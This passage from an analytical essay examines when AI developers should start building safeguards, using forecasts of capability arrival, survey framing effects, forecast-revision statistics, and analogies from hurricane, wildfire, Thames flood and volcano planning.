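So far R has been fixed at 12 months, but security projects overrun. Suppose instead that R has a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, which probably puts it between 8 and 18 months. If errors in the two forecasts are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.89. The chance that the capability arrives before the safeguards then rises from 19 to 22 percent. If R is as uncertain as T, the chance is 27 percent.

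The two forms of the trigger remain equivalent if the developer uses the time to spare, T − R, and acts when its α-percentile is zero or less. Comparing separate cautious figures, say the 10th percentile of T with the 90th percentile of R, is easier but makes the trigger much stricter than a true 10 percent trigger. With these numbers, it would fire when the median of T was still 56 months away and the chance of being late was only 4 percent. A true 10 percent trigger would fire when the median was 38 months away.

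The errors may not be independent either. If AI tools speed up work on safeguards as well as on capabilities, an early arrival tends to come with a short response time. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, the chance of being late is 16 percent, lower than when R was certain. If faster progress makes safeguards harder to build, the correlation is negative, and at −0.5 the chance of being late is 26 percent. A developer that expects AI to help build its safeguards is assuming a positive correlation, and should say so when it states R.

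### What still differs

A lead-time trigger differs from a risk threshold in how its time horizon is chosen. Surveys cover catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, and regulators limit risk per year, because those periods are convenient. A lead-time trigger instead uses the time each safeguard takes to complete, so it can separate safeguards that a single annual risk figure would not. With the forecast above and an α of 10 percent, a safeguard that takes six months can wait, since the chance of arrival within six months is 4 percent, but one that takes two years is long overdue, since the chance of arrival within two years is 50 percent.

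Lead-time forecasters needn't estimate misuse, but whoever sets the trigger still has to estimate harm, both to choose the capability threshold and to set α, which depends on the cost of being late. Suppose that finishing the safeguards a month early costs $20 million, and that each month without them adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost of a month's delay is $200 million, so α is 20 / 220, or about 9 percent. Someone who thinks the added risk is a tenth as large would put the cost of delay at $20 million and α at 50 percent. In the lognormal example, work would start when the median is 35 months away if α is 9 percent, and 12 months away if α is 50 percent.

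Anyone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor that such risk estimates are unreliable should therefore still be uneasy about a lead-time trigger. Its advantage is that a company and its critics can settle α before anyone knows which model it will affect, whereas a risk threshold requires a new estimate of harm for each model, often when the company is waiting to release it.

### People answer the two questions differently

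The proof assumes a forecaster with a single, consistent set of beliefs, but surveys of AI researchers suggest that real forecasters don't have one. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about timing in two forms, either fixing the probability and asking for the year by which an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening, or fixing the year and asking for the probability. They call the forms logically equivalent, apart from sampling different points on the same curve, but the form affected the answers to every prediction question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same two forms in a 2019 survey of 289 researchers.

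The largest test is an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, 15 percent of those contacted. Each person was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to give either years or probabilities throughout the survey, so differences between the researchers are unlikely to explain a large gap. On that basis, 1,714 people answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

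Those two figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, but the gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Researchers who gave years had median answers of 5 years for a 10 percent chance and 20 years for a 50 percent chance. Those who gave probabilities had median answers of 10 percent at 10 years, 30 percent at 20 years, and 50 percent at 40 years. If a safeguard took seven years to build and α was 10 percent, only the first group's answers would set off the trigger.

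The same thing happens with a narrower milestone. When the survey asked for the probability that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50 percent. But about 85 percent of the researchers asked for the year when that probability would reach 50 percent named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, and Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among online workers on Mechanical Turk, not only AI experts, but calls the evidence modest. One possible explanation is that people treat the numbers in a question as a guide to what a normal answer looks like. Someone who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may take 40 years as a reasonable timescale, while someone who reads "10, 50 and 90 percent" has to think of the years unprompted.

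The wording of the threshold can matter even more. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 people in the 2023 survey when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Yet a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and it didn't tell respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

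Pooling several forecasts can also break the equivalence. Suppose three forecasters put the 10th percentile at 6, 10 and 40 months, and R is 12 months. The median date is 10 months, so the lead-time trigger fires. Two of the three forecasters see at least a 10 percent chance within 12 months, so a trigger based on the median probability fires too. Adamczewski points out that the median always gives the same curve whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, which is not true of the mean. The mean of the three dates is almost 19 months, so a lead-time trigger based on it doesn't fire, even if the mean of the three probabilities is well above 10 percent. The mean date can also be badly distorted when a few people answer "never" or name a huge number. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the 50 percent date was more than a thousand years, against a median of 20.

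These surveys asked busy researchers for quick answers about events decades away. A small team that draws one full curve for a capability a year or two off can read both numbers from it, and the two will agree. A developer that relies on outside forecasters should ask the question both ways and have the forecasters reconcile their answers before comparing the result with R. It should also keep the wording, question form and pooling method the same from one forecast to the next. This is especially important for a trigger on excess shortening, because switching from asking for probabilities to asking for years could halve the lead time even if the forecasters' beliefs haven't changed.

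## What does it show when an estimate shrinks faster than time passes?

Excess shortening, the part of a fall in lead time that the passing of time doesn't account for, equals the number of months by which the estimated arrival date has moved earlier. In the example of the basic rule, where the lead time fell from 30 months in January to 17 in May, the monthly estimates might have looked like this:

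| Estimate made in | Lead time | Estimated arrival | Fall since last month | Excess shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 30 months | July 2029 | | |
| February | 29 months | July 2029 | 1 | 0 |
| March | 26 months | May 2029 | 3 | 2 |
| April | 27 months | July 2029 | −1 | −2 |
| May | 17 months | October 2028 | 10 | 9 |

Between January and February, the forecast arrival date stayed the same, so the lead time fell only by the month that had passed. In March the forecasters moved the date two months earlier. In April they reversed that change, so the lead time rose even though another month had passed.

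By May, the estimated date had moved nine months earlier in total. Using excess shortening as a trigger means treating that shift as a warning in itself, which makes sense only if a recent fall in the estimate is evidence about the future that the latest estimate doesn't already reflect.

### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

Someone who expects to lower an estimate next month should lower it today. A coherent forecaster's mean arrival date is therefore a martingale, meaning its expected next value, given everything known now, is its current value. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, use this property as a standard for judging forecasts and note that successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated.

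For example, a forecaster thinks that next month's model has a one-in-four chance of passing a hard test. If it passes, the mean arrival date will be 18 months from today, and if it fails, 34 months. Today's mean is therefore 0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 34 = 30 months. The estimate has a three-in-four chance of moving 4 months later and a one-in-four chance of moving 12 months earlier, so the average change is zero.

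In writing about how people form beliefs on AI risk, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) stresses that the direction of a change of mind can be predictable in this way. But nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their probability for something will later double. If they thought it 60 percent likely, the average of their future probabilities would be at least 1.2 times the present one, when the two should be equal.

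It follows that the mean lead time falls by one month per month on average, and that a larger fall reflects new information. How large a revision should be depends on how much the forecaster has learned. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that a coherent forecaster's squared revisions add up, on average, to the fall in the variance of the forecast. If the table shows means, the squared revisions come to 0 + 4 + 4 + 81 = 89. That would be about right if the standard deviation had fallen from 16 months to 13, since 256 − 169 = 87. If it were still 16 months, the forecasters would have moved the date a long way without becoming any surer of it. The estimates alone can't show whether a forecaster is coherent, because even a wildly erratic series of means could be the likely result of some coherent process.

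A forecaster can expect the median estimate to fall even when the mean is expected to stay the same. For example, a new training method might have a 40 percent chance of working, with the capability arriving in 12 months if it works and in 60 months if it doesn't. The median is 60 months because failure is more likely. Once the result is known, the median will be either 12 or 60 months, which averages 40.8. The forecaster should therefore expect the median to fall by about 19 months on average, while the mean starts at 40.8 months and is expected to stay there.

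AI forecasts are often medians, so some predictable shortening is compatible with good forecasting. A developer can avoid this problem by tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028. Foster and Stine show that this probability is also a martingale. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) shows why the date has to stay fixed, using the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The official probability of tropical-storm winds in New York two days ahead went from 6 percent to 42 percent to under 1 percent on consecutive days, because each forecast was for a different day. The probability for 29 October rose from 14 percent to 92 percent over four days.

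### When waiting gives no warning

In a month without news, a forecaster may learn only that the capability hasn't arrived yet. Pruss (2023) retells a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable repairman who is certain to come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. As the morning passes without him, the afternoon becomes more likely. If he was equally likely to come at any moment, the average wait is four hours at 8 a.m. and three hours at 10 a.m., so it falls by only one hour while two hours pass.

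Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, give the general formula. If m is the mean remaining time and r is the hazard, the rate at which arrivals occur among cases where nothing has arrived yet, then while nothing happens m changes at the rate

m′ = rm − 1.

Neither r nor m can be negative, so waiting alone can't reduce the mean, m, by more than one month per month. If the mean falls faster than that, the forecasters must have learned something else.

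Now suppose the capability has a 1 in 24 chance of arriving each month, however long people have waited. The mean lead time is 24 months. After one month, there is a 1 in 24 chance that the capability has arrived, 23 months before the estimated date. Otherwise the mean lead time is still 24 months, so the estimated date has moved one month later. These changes balance, since 23 × 1/24 = 1 × 23/24, so the martingale property holds. But the mean lead time does not shrink until the capability arrives.

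A trigger on excess shortening would never fire in this case, even though the chance of arrival within 12 months stays at 40 percent. If the safeguards take 12 months and the developer adds no margin, a basic rule that uses the median wouldn't fire either, because the median stays at 17 months. A basic rule that uses the 10th percentile would fire on the first day, because that percentile is three months away.

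Excess shortening can therefore warn only of a process with visible precursors, such as the tremors that quicken before some volcanic eruptions. An AI ability that improves gradually from one model to the next, with measurable gains in test scores, is a good candidate for this kind of warning. A new training idea that could come in any month is much closer to the constant hazard, and a developer worried about one needs to use a low percentile of the lead-time estimate or have safeguards ready in advance.

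### The objection from efficient forecasts

Regnier's paper contains the main argument against a separate trigger for how fast the estimate shrinks. She calls a series of forecasts efficient if nobody could improve the latest one using only the earlier ones. In an efficient series, past revisions don't help predict the next one. Her proofs are for probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to a mean arrival date.

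Two developers might both estimate a lead time of 17 months in May, after one estimated 30 months in January and the other estimated 21. If both forecasts are efficient and equally uncertain, both developers should expect the same future, with the lead time falling by one month per month on average. But a trigger on excess shortening would make only the first developer act.

Extrapolating revisions can also give absurd results. In March 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence about ten years away, and a reader who extended the recent rate of revision, about 16 years per year, found that it would arrive on Halloween (Leong, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that forecasters who had moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 mostly moved them later in 2025 and earlier again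 in 2026.

The objection is correct for efficient forecasts. Anyone arguing for the separate trigger has to show that real forecasts are inefficient in a way that makes further shortening likely after the first.

### Do real forecasters underreact?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters use news as soon as they have it. If they do, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. In 50 of his 51 tests, on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, the correlation was positive, meaning that forecasters who had recently raised or cut an estimate tended to move it in the same direction again. In a passage that Regnier quotes, he writes that efficient forecasts "appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly", while inefficient ones look smoother because they incorporate it slowly.

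Suppose each revision is on average half the size of the last. If an estimate falls from 30 months to 25 in one month, it has shortened by four months more than the time that passed. The developer should then expect further excess shortening of two months, then one, then half a month, and so on, for a total of four, and should treat the estimate as 21 months. If each revision is only a fifth of the last, the further shortening totals one month, which a modest margin would cover.

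Augenblick and Rabin's main test compares how much people change their minds with how much they learn. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50 percent. For a coherent forecaster, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty. For example, the probability that two coin tosses both give heads starts at 25 percent, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to either 0 or 100, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty removed by the tosses.

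They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20 percent too much. Random reporting error is unlikely to explain this, because someone who really believed 50 percent would have to be off by about 13 percentage points. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second. An algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning a baseball game moved about 7 percent too little, and prices on a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount. The excess was far larger when Americans estimated their own future wages. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that movement in these expectations was 518 percent of the reduction in uncertainty.

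Too much movement is usually a sign of overreaction, whereas Nordhaus's correlations are a sign of underreaction. Both results can be right, because the movement test mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50 percent. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one outcome. The strength of the news also matters. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A lead-time estimate that falls after a long series of minor announcements may therefore partly recover, while one that falls after a model has clearly passed a difficult test may fall further.

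Averaging can also make a group look slow to update when none of its members is. If ten forecasters each move their estimated arrival date ten months earlier after studying a new result, and a different two study it each month, the group's mean moves two months earlier each month for five months, even though each forecaster updates only once. Anyone who noticed the pattern after the first month could have predicted the rest.

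None of these studies was about dangerous AI capabilities, so a developer would have to test its own forecasters. It can look for correlated revisions without knowing when the capability arrived, which may never be clear. It needs many revisions, because correct estimates can also move in one direction several times in a row, so a single run proves little. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50 percent chance of making one in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 12.5 percent and doubles after each week without a gaffe, to 25, 50 and finally 100 percent.

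### When speed deserves its own trigger

A separate trigger is useful when the latest estimate is probably behind the evidence, which might happen because of slow reporting or underreaction to strong evidence. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares an official American forecast with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. When the two disagree, the forecast later tends to move towards the market, about four times as far as the market moves towards it. When the gap is 1.5°F, each hourly update closes only 0.06°F of it on average.

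AI forecasts can lag for more ordinary reasons. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a 2026 forum post, says that quarterly updates from one respected group are out of date by the time they appear. Forecasters may also deliberately hold back revisions, since users can lose trust in forecasts that change often or by large amounts. *Spare change* discusses this problem for weather warnings. If a developer suspects either kind of delay, a large fall in the published lead time is a reason to ask for a new estimate immediately.

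When progress speeds up further progress, forecasters who assume the current speed will continue can overestimate the time left. Suppose a capability needs 30 units of research and the developer now completes one unit a month. The developer's AI tools increase that speed by 5 percent every month, but the forecasters divide the remaining work by the latest speed.

| Months elapsed | Work left | Units per month | Estimated lead time | True time left |
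|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 30.0 months | 18.8 months |
| 3 | 26.8 | 1.16 | 23.2 months | 15.8 months |
| 6 | 23.2 | 1.34 | 17.3 months | 12.8 months |
| 10 | 17.4 | 1.63 | 10.7 months | 8.8 months |

If the safeguards take 12 months to prepare and the developer allows no margin, the basic rule fires in month 10, more than three months too late. A trigger that fires when the estimate shrinks within a quarter by three months more than the time that passes would fire in month 3, when the estimated date has moved 3.8 months earlier. The safeguards would then be ready almost four months before they are needed.

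The separate speed trigger helps here because the forecasters left out the acceleration. Had they included it, they would have estimated 18.8 months at the start and had no reason to revise the date. The basic rule would then have fired in month 7, and the safeguards would have been finished only about a week late. Even with the poor forecast, a six-month margin would have been just enough, because the basic rule would have fired in month 6. Better forecasting is therefore the first remedy, and a speed trigger protects against feedback that the forecasters have missed or underestimated.

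### Noise and the cost of smoothing

Estimates also move because of random error. Suppose the true arrival date never changes, but each monthly estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of two months. The difference between two estimates contains both errors, so the variance doubles to 2 × 2² = 8, and the standard deviation is 2.8 months. Augenblick and Rabin derive the same doubling for their own test, where noise makes people seem to change their minds too much. If a developer compares each estimate with the one from three months before, and acts when the lead time has shrunk by at least three months more than the time that passed, about 14 percent of its comparisons would produce a false alarm. If it checks every month, it would get at least one false alarm in more than 80 percent of years.

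Noise can also hide underreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of how AI agents update their beliefs, notes that a single bad estimate affects two successive revisions in opposite directions. If one month's estimate is too low, the lead time seems to shorten and then lengthen again, as it did in March and April in the first table. This creates a negative correlation between revisions, which can cancel the positive correlation that underreaction produces. A forecasting team that underreacts could therefore pass Nordhaus's test if its estimates are also noisy.

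The developer could remove much of the noise by averaging the three estimated arrival dates in each quarter and comparing the result with the previous quarter's average. The standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.6 months, and about 3 percent of comparisons produce a false alarm, or roughly one every eight years at four comparisons a year. The developer should average the dates and not the lead times, because a three-month average of lead times is a month out of date even when the estimated arrival date hasn't changed.

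Averaging delays the start of work on the safeguards. In the first table, the May estimate of 17 months is below the 18-month threshold, so the basic rule fires that month. With a three-month average of the arrival dates, the lead time is still 22 months in May. If the forecasters stick to October 2028, it falls to 19 months in June and 15 in July, so work begins two months later than under the basic rule. That delay is tolerable, because a 12-month job would still finish three months before the capability arrived. With a 12-month average, and an estimate that had stayed at July 2029 throughout the previous year, work would begin in October 2027 and finish just as the capability arrived.

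The delay matters more when progress is accelerating. In the example with AI tools, comparing quarterly averages would delay the speed trigger from month 3 to month 6, leaving 12.8 months for the 12-month job.

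## How do flood, fire, storm and volcano planners act on time left?

Storms, wildfires, floods and eruptions recur, so planners can check their lead-time rules against past events, which nobody can yet do for dangerous AI capabilities. Planners can check rules that cover hours or days more easily than rules that cover decades.

### Hurricanes

To apply the basic rule to hurricanes in the United States, federal forecasters estimate when dangerous winds will arrive, and county officials estimate how long it takes to get people out.

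Under the National Hurricane Center's *New Definitions of Tropical Storm and Hurricane Watches and Warnings for 2010*, forecasters issue a hurricane watch, meaning that a hurricane is possible, 48 hours before they expect tropical-storm-force winds. They issue a hurricane warning, meaning that they expect a hurricane, 36 hours before those winds, according to the National Weather Service. Forecasters time both alerts to tropical-storm-force winds, which start at 39 miles per hour, rather than hurricane-force winds, which start at 74, because people find it hard to prepare once the weaker winds begin.

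AI developers could likewise measure lead time up to the last date a safeguard would still help. For protection against theft, that date may come weeks before anyone finishes testing the model.

The counties' estimate is called the clearance time. Lee County, in Florida, measures it from the evacuation order until the last evacuee has left the danger zone or reached a shelter. Moving people within the county can take 41 hours, and getting them out of Southwest Florida can take 89, because there are so few roads. Further north, the *Storm Evacuation Forecast & Shelter-in-Place Scenarios Study* (2022), from Hillsborough County's Transportation Planning Organization (TPO), projects 24 hours for a Category 3 storm.

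| Evacuation | Clearance time | Spare time if ordered at the 48-hour watch | Spare time if ordered at the 36-hour warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County, Category 3 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Within Lee County | 41 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours too late |
| Out of Southwest Florida | 89 hours | 41 hours too late | 53 hours too late |

A notice period that suits Hillsborough is therefore too short for Lee County, where officials may have to order evacuations while the weather is still fine. A law that made AI developers act a fixed 12 months before a threshold would have the same weakness, because 12 months is plenty of time to build a misuse filter but far too little to build a secure data centre.

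In 2010 the center lengthened both notice periods by 12 hours, which ARRL (2010), the American amateur radio association, attributed to better forecasts of storm tracks. The average error had fallen by more than half in 20 years, according to the forecasting company Weather Underground, and the center had debated for years how to use the improvement. It could have kept the old notice periods and warned a shorter stretch of coast, which would have spared more people a needless evacuation. Longer notice spares fewer people, because a forecast for two days ahead is less accurate than one for tomorrow. The center could weigh these options only because it compares its predicted tracks with the paths storms take.

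### Wildfires

Fire commanders often use landmarks as triggers. If a fire crosses a particular ridge, river or road, they tell the people in its path to leave. In 2005, Cova, Dennison and two colleagues proposed a way to calculate where such lines should go. *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire* (Larsen, Dennison and colleagues, 2011) defines the resulting line, called a trigger buffer, as a boundary drawn around a community in advance. When a fire crosses it, officials recommend evacuation.

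To draw the boundary, a planner models how quickly a fire could reach the community from each point around it. The boundary joins the points where the shortest arrival time equals the evacuation time. If a town needs three hours to evacuate and a fire could approach from the east at 2 kilometres an hour, the eastern boundary is 6 kilometres away. On the sheltered western side, where a fire would cover only half a kilometre an hour, the boundary is 1.5 kilometres away. A stronger wind that doubled the fire's speed from the east would push the eastern boundary out to 12 kilometres.

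This method does the forecasting beforehand, so during the fire someone only has to see where the flames are. An early-warning evaluation could work the same way, with a test score as the boundary. The developer would set that score below the capability threshold by the most progress that could plausibly occur during the response time. The buffer would then widen as progress sped up, whereas Anthropic's sixfold buffer was fixed, like a fire boundary drawn at the same distance from a town whatever the wind.

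Response time can matter more than the hazard. In *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance*, Fryer, Dennison and Cova modelled firefighters escaping on foot, by fire engine and by bulldozer, in conditions based on a 2007 California fire. They also varied the weather and vegetation, but escape time had the largest effect on the size of the buffer. Earlier models relied on a decision maker to supply the evacuation time, whereas Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) estimated it with a traffic simulation. AI developers mostly still rely on expert guesses about how long the slowest safeguards take.

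When evacuation would be too slow to keep residents from being caught on the road, fire commanders may tell them to shelter where they are. An AI developer's equivalent fallback is to stop training or take a model offline, and the developer needs to prepare for that before the lead time falls below the response time.

Larsen and colleagues' test and Fryer and colleagues' model both used past fires. Such studies can show whether a boundary would have left enough time, but not whether a commander would have given the order promptly or residents would have obeyed it.

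### Flood defences on the Thames

Flood planning on the Thames is the closest parallel to a shrinking AI lead time, because the hazard approaches gradually, the response is slow, and its estimated date keeps changing. The Thames Barrier is a row of gates across the river in east London that operators close against storm tides. After a disastrous flood in 1953, Britain took about 30 years to plan and build the barrier and its associated walls. Rising seas will eventually make these defences inadequate, and the Environment Agency, the public body responsible, plans to upgrade them under a programme called Thames Estuary 2100.

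*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how flood planners can decide when to act. They choose an indicator, such as sea level, and fix the value at which they will need new defences. They forecast when the indicator will reach that value, then subtract the years needed for planning and construction to get the decision point. (Ramsbottom and Reeder call this period the "lead time", but AI planners would call it the response time.) To allow for uncertainty, planners count back from the early end of the forecast range, which has the same effect as using a low percentile.

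The time left to replace flood defences depends heavily on how fast the sea is rising. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. In the highest official scenario, it rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, or about 10.5 millimetres a year. Suppose the defences will be adequate until the sea has risen another 300 millimetres, and replacing them takes 30 years. They would remain adequate for about 83 years at 3.6 millimetres a year, but for only about 29 years at 10.5 millimetres, which is too short to replace them in time.

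| Assumed rise per year | Time until the sea has risen 300 mm | Latest date to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 mm | 214 years | 184 years from now |
| 3.6 mm | 83 years | 53 years from now |
| 10.5 mm | 29 years | about a year ago |

Suppose the planners begin with the middle row, and over the next ten years the sea rises by 50 millimetres and its rate of rise increases to 6 millimetres a year. At that rate, the remaining 250 millimetres would take 42 years. The lead time has fallen by 42 years in a ten-year period, so the excess shortening is about 32 years. The time left before work must start has dropped from 53 years to 12.

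Only about 4 of those 32 years come from the sea being 14 millimetres higher than expected. The other 28 come from assuming that the faster rise will continue. If the faster rise is temporary, most of the shift was a mistake, but the planners have only 12 years to find out.

The Environment Agency's real forecasts use climate projections and tidal models, so they don't simply extend the latest rate. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the 2023 revision of its main dates, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* also lists the current dates.

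| Step | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Finish first raising of walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Finish first raising of walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Finish second raising of walls upstream | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency brought forward the first raising upstream because the lead time had shrunk. It brought forward the choice about the barrier because it now allows 30 years between choosing and finishing the new defences, instead of 20, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It still expects to need those defences in 2070. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A trigger on excess shortening would have missed both changes in planning time, because it follows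 only the estimated date of the hazard. An AI developer therefore has to keep revising its estimate of its response time as well as the estimated date of the hazard.

The upstream date depends on how often the barrier closes. If operators have to close it more than about 50 times a year on average, they will have too little time to maintain it. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates many possible futures, including tidal cycles and storm surges. Because of its results and new climate data, the agency brought the deadline forward by 15 years. Yet the 2021 review had found no statistically significant increase in closures. There had been only three years with more than ten closures since the barrier opened, though one of them had 50. The agency was right not to wait for a clear trend because, as Ramsbottom and Reeder warned, monitoring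 may not detect changes until it is too late to respond.

The agency keeps the required wall heights fixed and changes only the dates, which makes it harder to put off expensive work by relaxing the standard. Some other inputs have changed. Ramsbottom and Reeder's 2008 version allowed 70 closures a year, not 50. The 2021 review also found that the baseline for storm tides downstream was lower than the original plan had assumed, which on its own would have allowed a later date for the first raising there. An AI lead time could similarly change if somebody corrected a test's scoring, even though no model had improved or got worse.

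The Environment Agency monitors its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Five years is a sixth of the 30 years allowed for the barrier. An AI developer with a 12-month response time would have to review its estimates every two months to keep the same proportion.

To prevent later delays, the agency also wants to secure land for every possible barrier site by 2050, because planning processes are slow and land along the estuary is in heavy demand. Some of that land will turn out to be unnecessary. Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest other early steps, such as doing some preliminary design work and building foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall.

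None of the plan's main deadlines has arrived, so nobody knows whether the method leads to decisions in time. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote an assessment that researchers have done "very little work" to evaluate this style of planning in use. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke argues that the agency should choose before 2040, because the original barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood. The same delay after a decision in 2040 would end in 2071, one year after the 2070 deadline.

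*Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), published by RIA Novosti in August, relays a *Financial Times* report that Britain will have to build the new Thames barrier 20 years earlier because of climate change. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, a response that takes 30 years should have started in 2020. Planners would then have to build faster or strengthen the existing defences in the meantime.

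### Volcanoes and landslides

Before a slope collapses or a volcano erupts, the ground often moves faster and small earthquakes become more frequent. In 1985, Fukuzono used this acceleration to estimate when a slope would collapse, and in 1988 Voight extended the idea to volcanic eruptions.

Let v be the rate of the warning signal, such as millimetres of movement per day. The method assumes that the signal accelerates in proportion to a power of its own rate. One reason to expect this is that cracks grow and join up, which weakens the rock and lets more cracks form. In the simplest version, the power is two:

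dv/dt = Av²,

where A is a constant. Now consider the inverse of the rate, 1/v. By the chain rule, it changes at

d(1/v)/dt = −(1/v²) × dv/dt = −(1/v²) × Av² = −A.

Since A is constant, the inverse rate falls along a straight line. If the rate is v₀ at the start, the line is

1/v = 1/v₀ − At,

which reaches zero at t = 1/(Av₀). At that moment, the predicted rate is infinite. No slope can move infinitely fast, so forecasters treat this as the time when the slope will fail or the eruption will start.

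| Day | Movement per day | Inverse rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 mm | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 mm | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3.3 mm | 0.3 |
| 30 | 5.0 mm | 0.2 |
| 40 | 10.0 mm | 0.1 |

In this invented example, the inverse rate falls by 0.01 a day, so the line reaches zero on day 50. By day 20, daily movement has increased by only 1.3 millimetres, which might not worry anyone, but planners could already extend the line to day 50.

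Small measurement errors matter a lot at that stage. If someone measures the day-20 movement 10 percent too low, a line through the first and latest points reaches zero on day 60; if they measure it 10 percent too high, the line reaches zero on day 44. The same errors on day 40 give dates between day 49 and day 51. The estimate therefore becomes more accurate as the time left to act on it shrinks. That may be good enough if a village can be cleared in a day, but it would be little help to someone who needs a month.

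The straight line also depends on the power being two. With a power of one, the signal grows exponentially, and its inverse approaches zero without reaching it. An AI measure that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, so its curve gives no date until somebody chooses a threshold.

Researchers have fitted the method to many landslides and eruptions, including explosive ones, but mostly after the event. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* tests the method on laboratory and volcano data, and concludes that the method's assumptions don't match the errors in the data. For example, random variation might turn an expected 4 earthquakes a day into anything from 2 to 6, so the inverse ranges from 0.17 to 0.5. An expected 100 might vary between 90 and 110, so the inverse ranges only from 0.009 to 0.011. Standard line-fitting treats the two points as equally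 reliable, so the noisy early counts can tilt the line.

Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, tested a simpler rule on 15 past eruptions. They raised a five-day alarm whenever the average number of earthquakes over five days was high enough. The alarms covered 65 percent of the eruptions while being active less than 20 percent of the time. That is roughly three times the share that random alarms active for a fifth of the time would have covered. But the rule also produced many false alarms and missed about five eruptions.

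Forecasting methods tend to look more accurate when they are tested on past eruptions. The analyst already knows that an eruption occurred and roughly when the acceleration began, and can leave out volcanoes that showed unrest but didn't erupt. If 20 volcanoes show the same acceleration and five erupt, a study of only those five would make the acceleration look like a perfect warning sign, but someone who had acted on it at the time would have raised 15 false alarms. Analysts can avoid this problem by setting the rule before testing it on new data. Volcanologists did this at Whakaari, in New Zealand, where they built models from past eruptions and tested one in real time for 18 months. They then improved the system and reassessed its accuracy based on the results.

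### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Some climate scientists fear that warming could push it past a tipping point, after which it would collapse. In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that this would happen between 2025 and 2095, most likely around mid-century.

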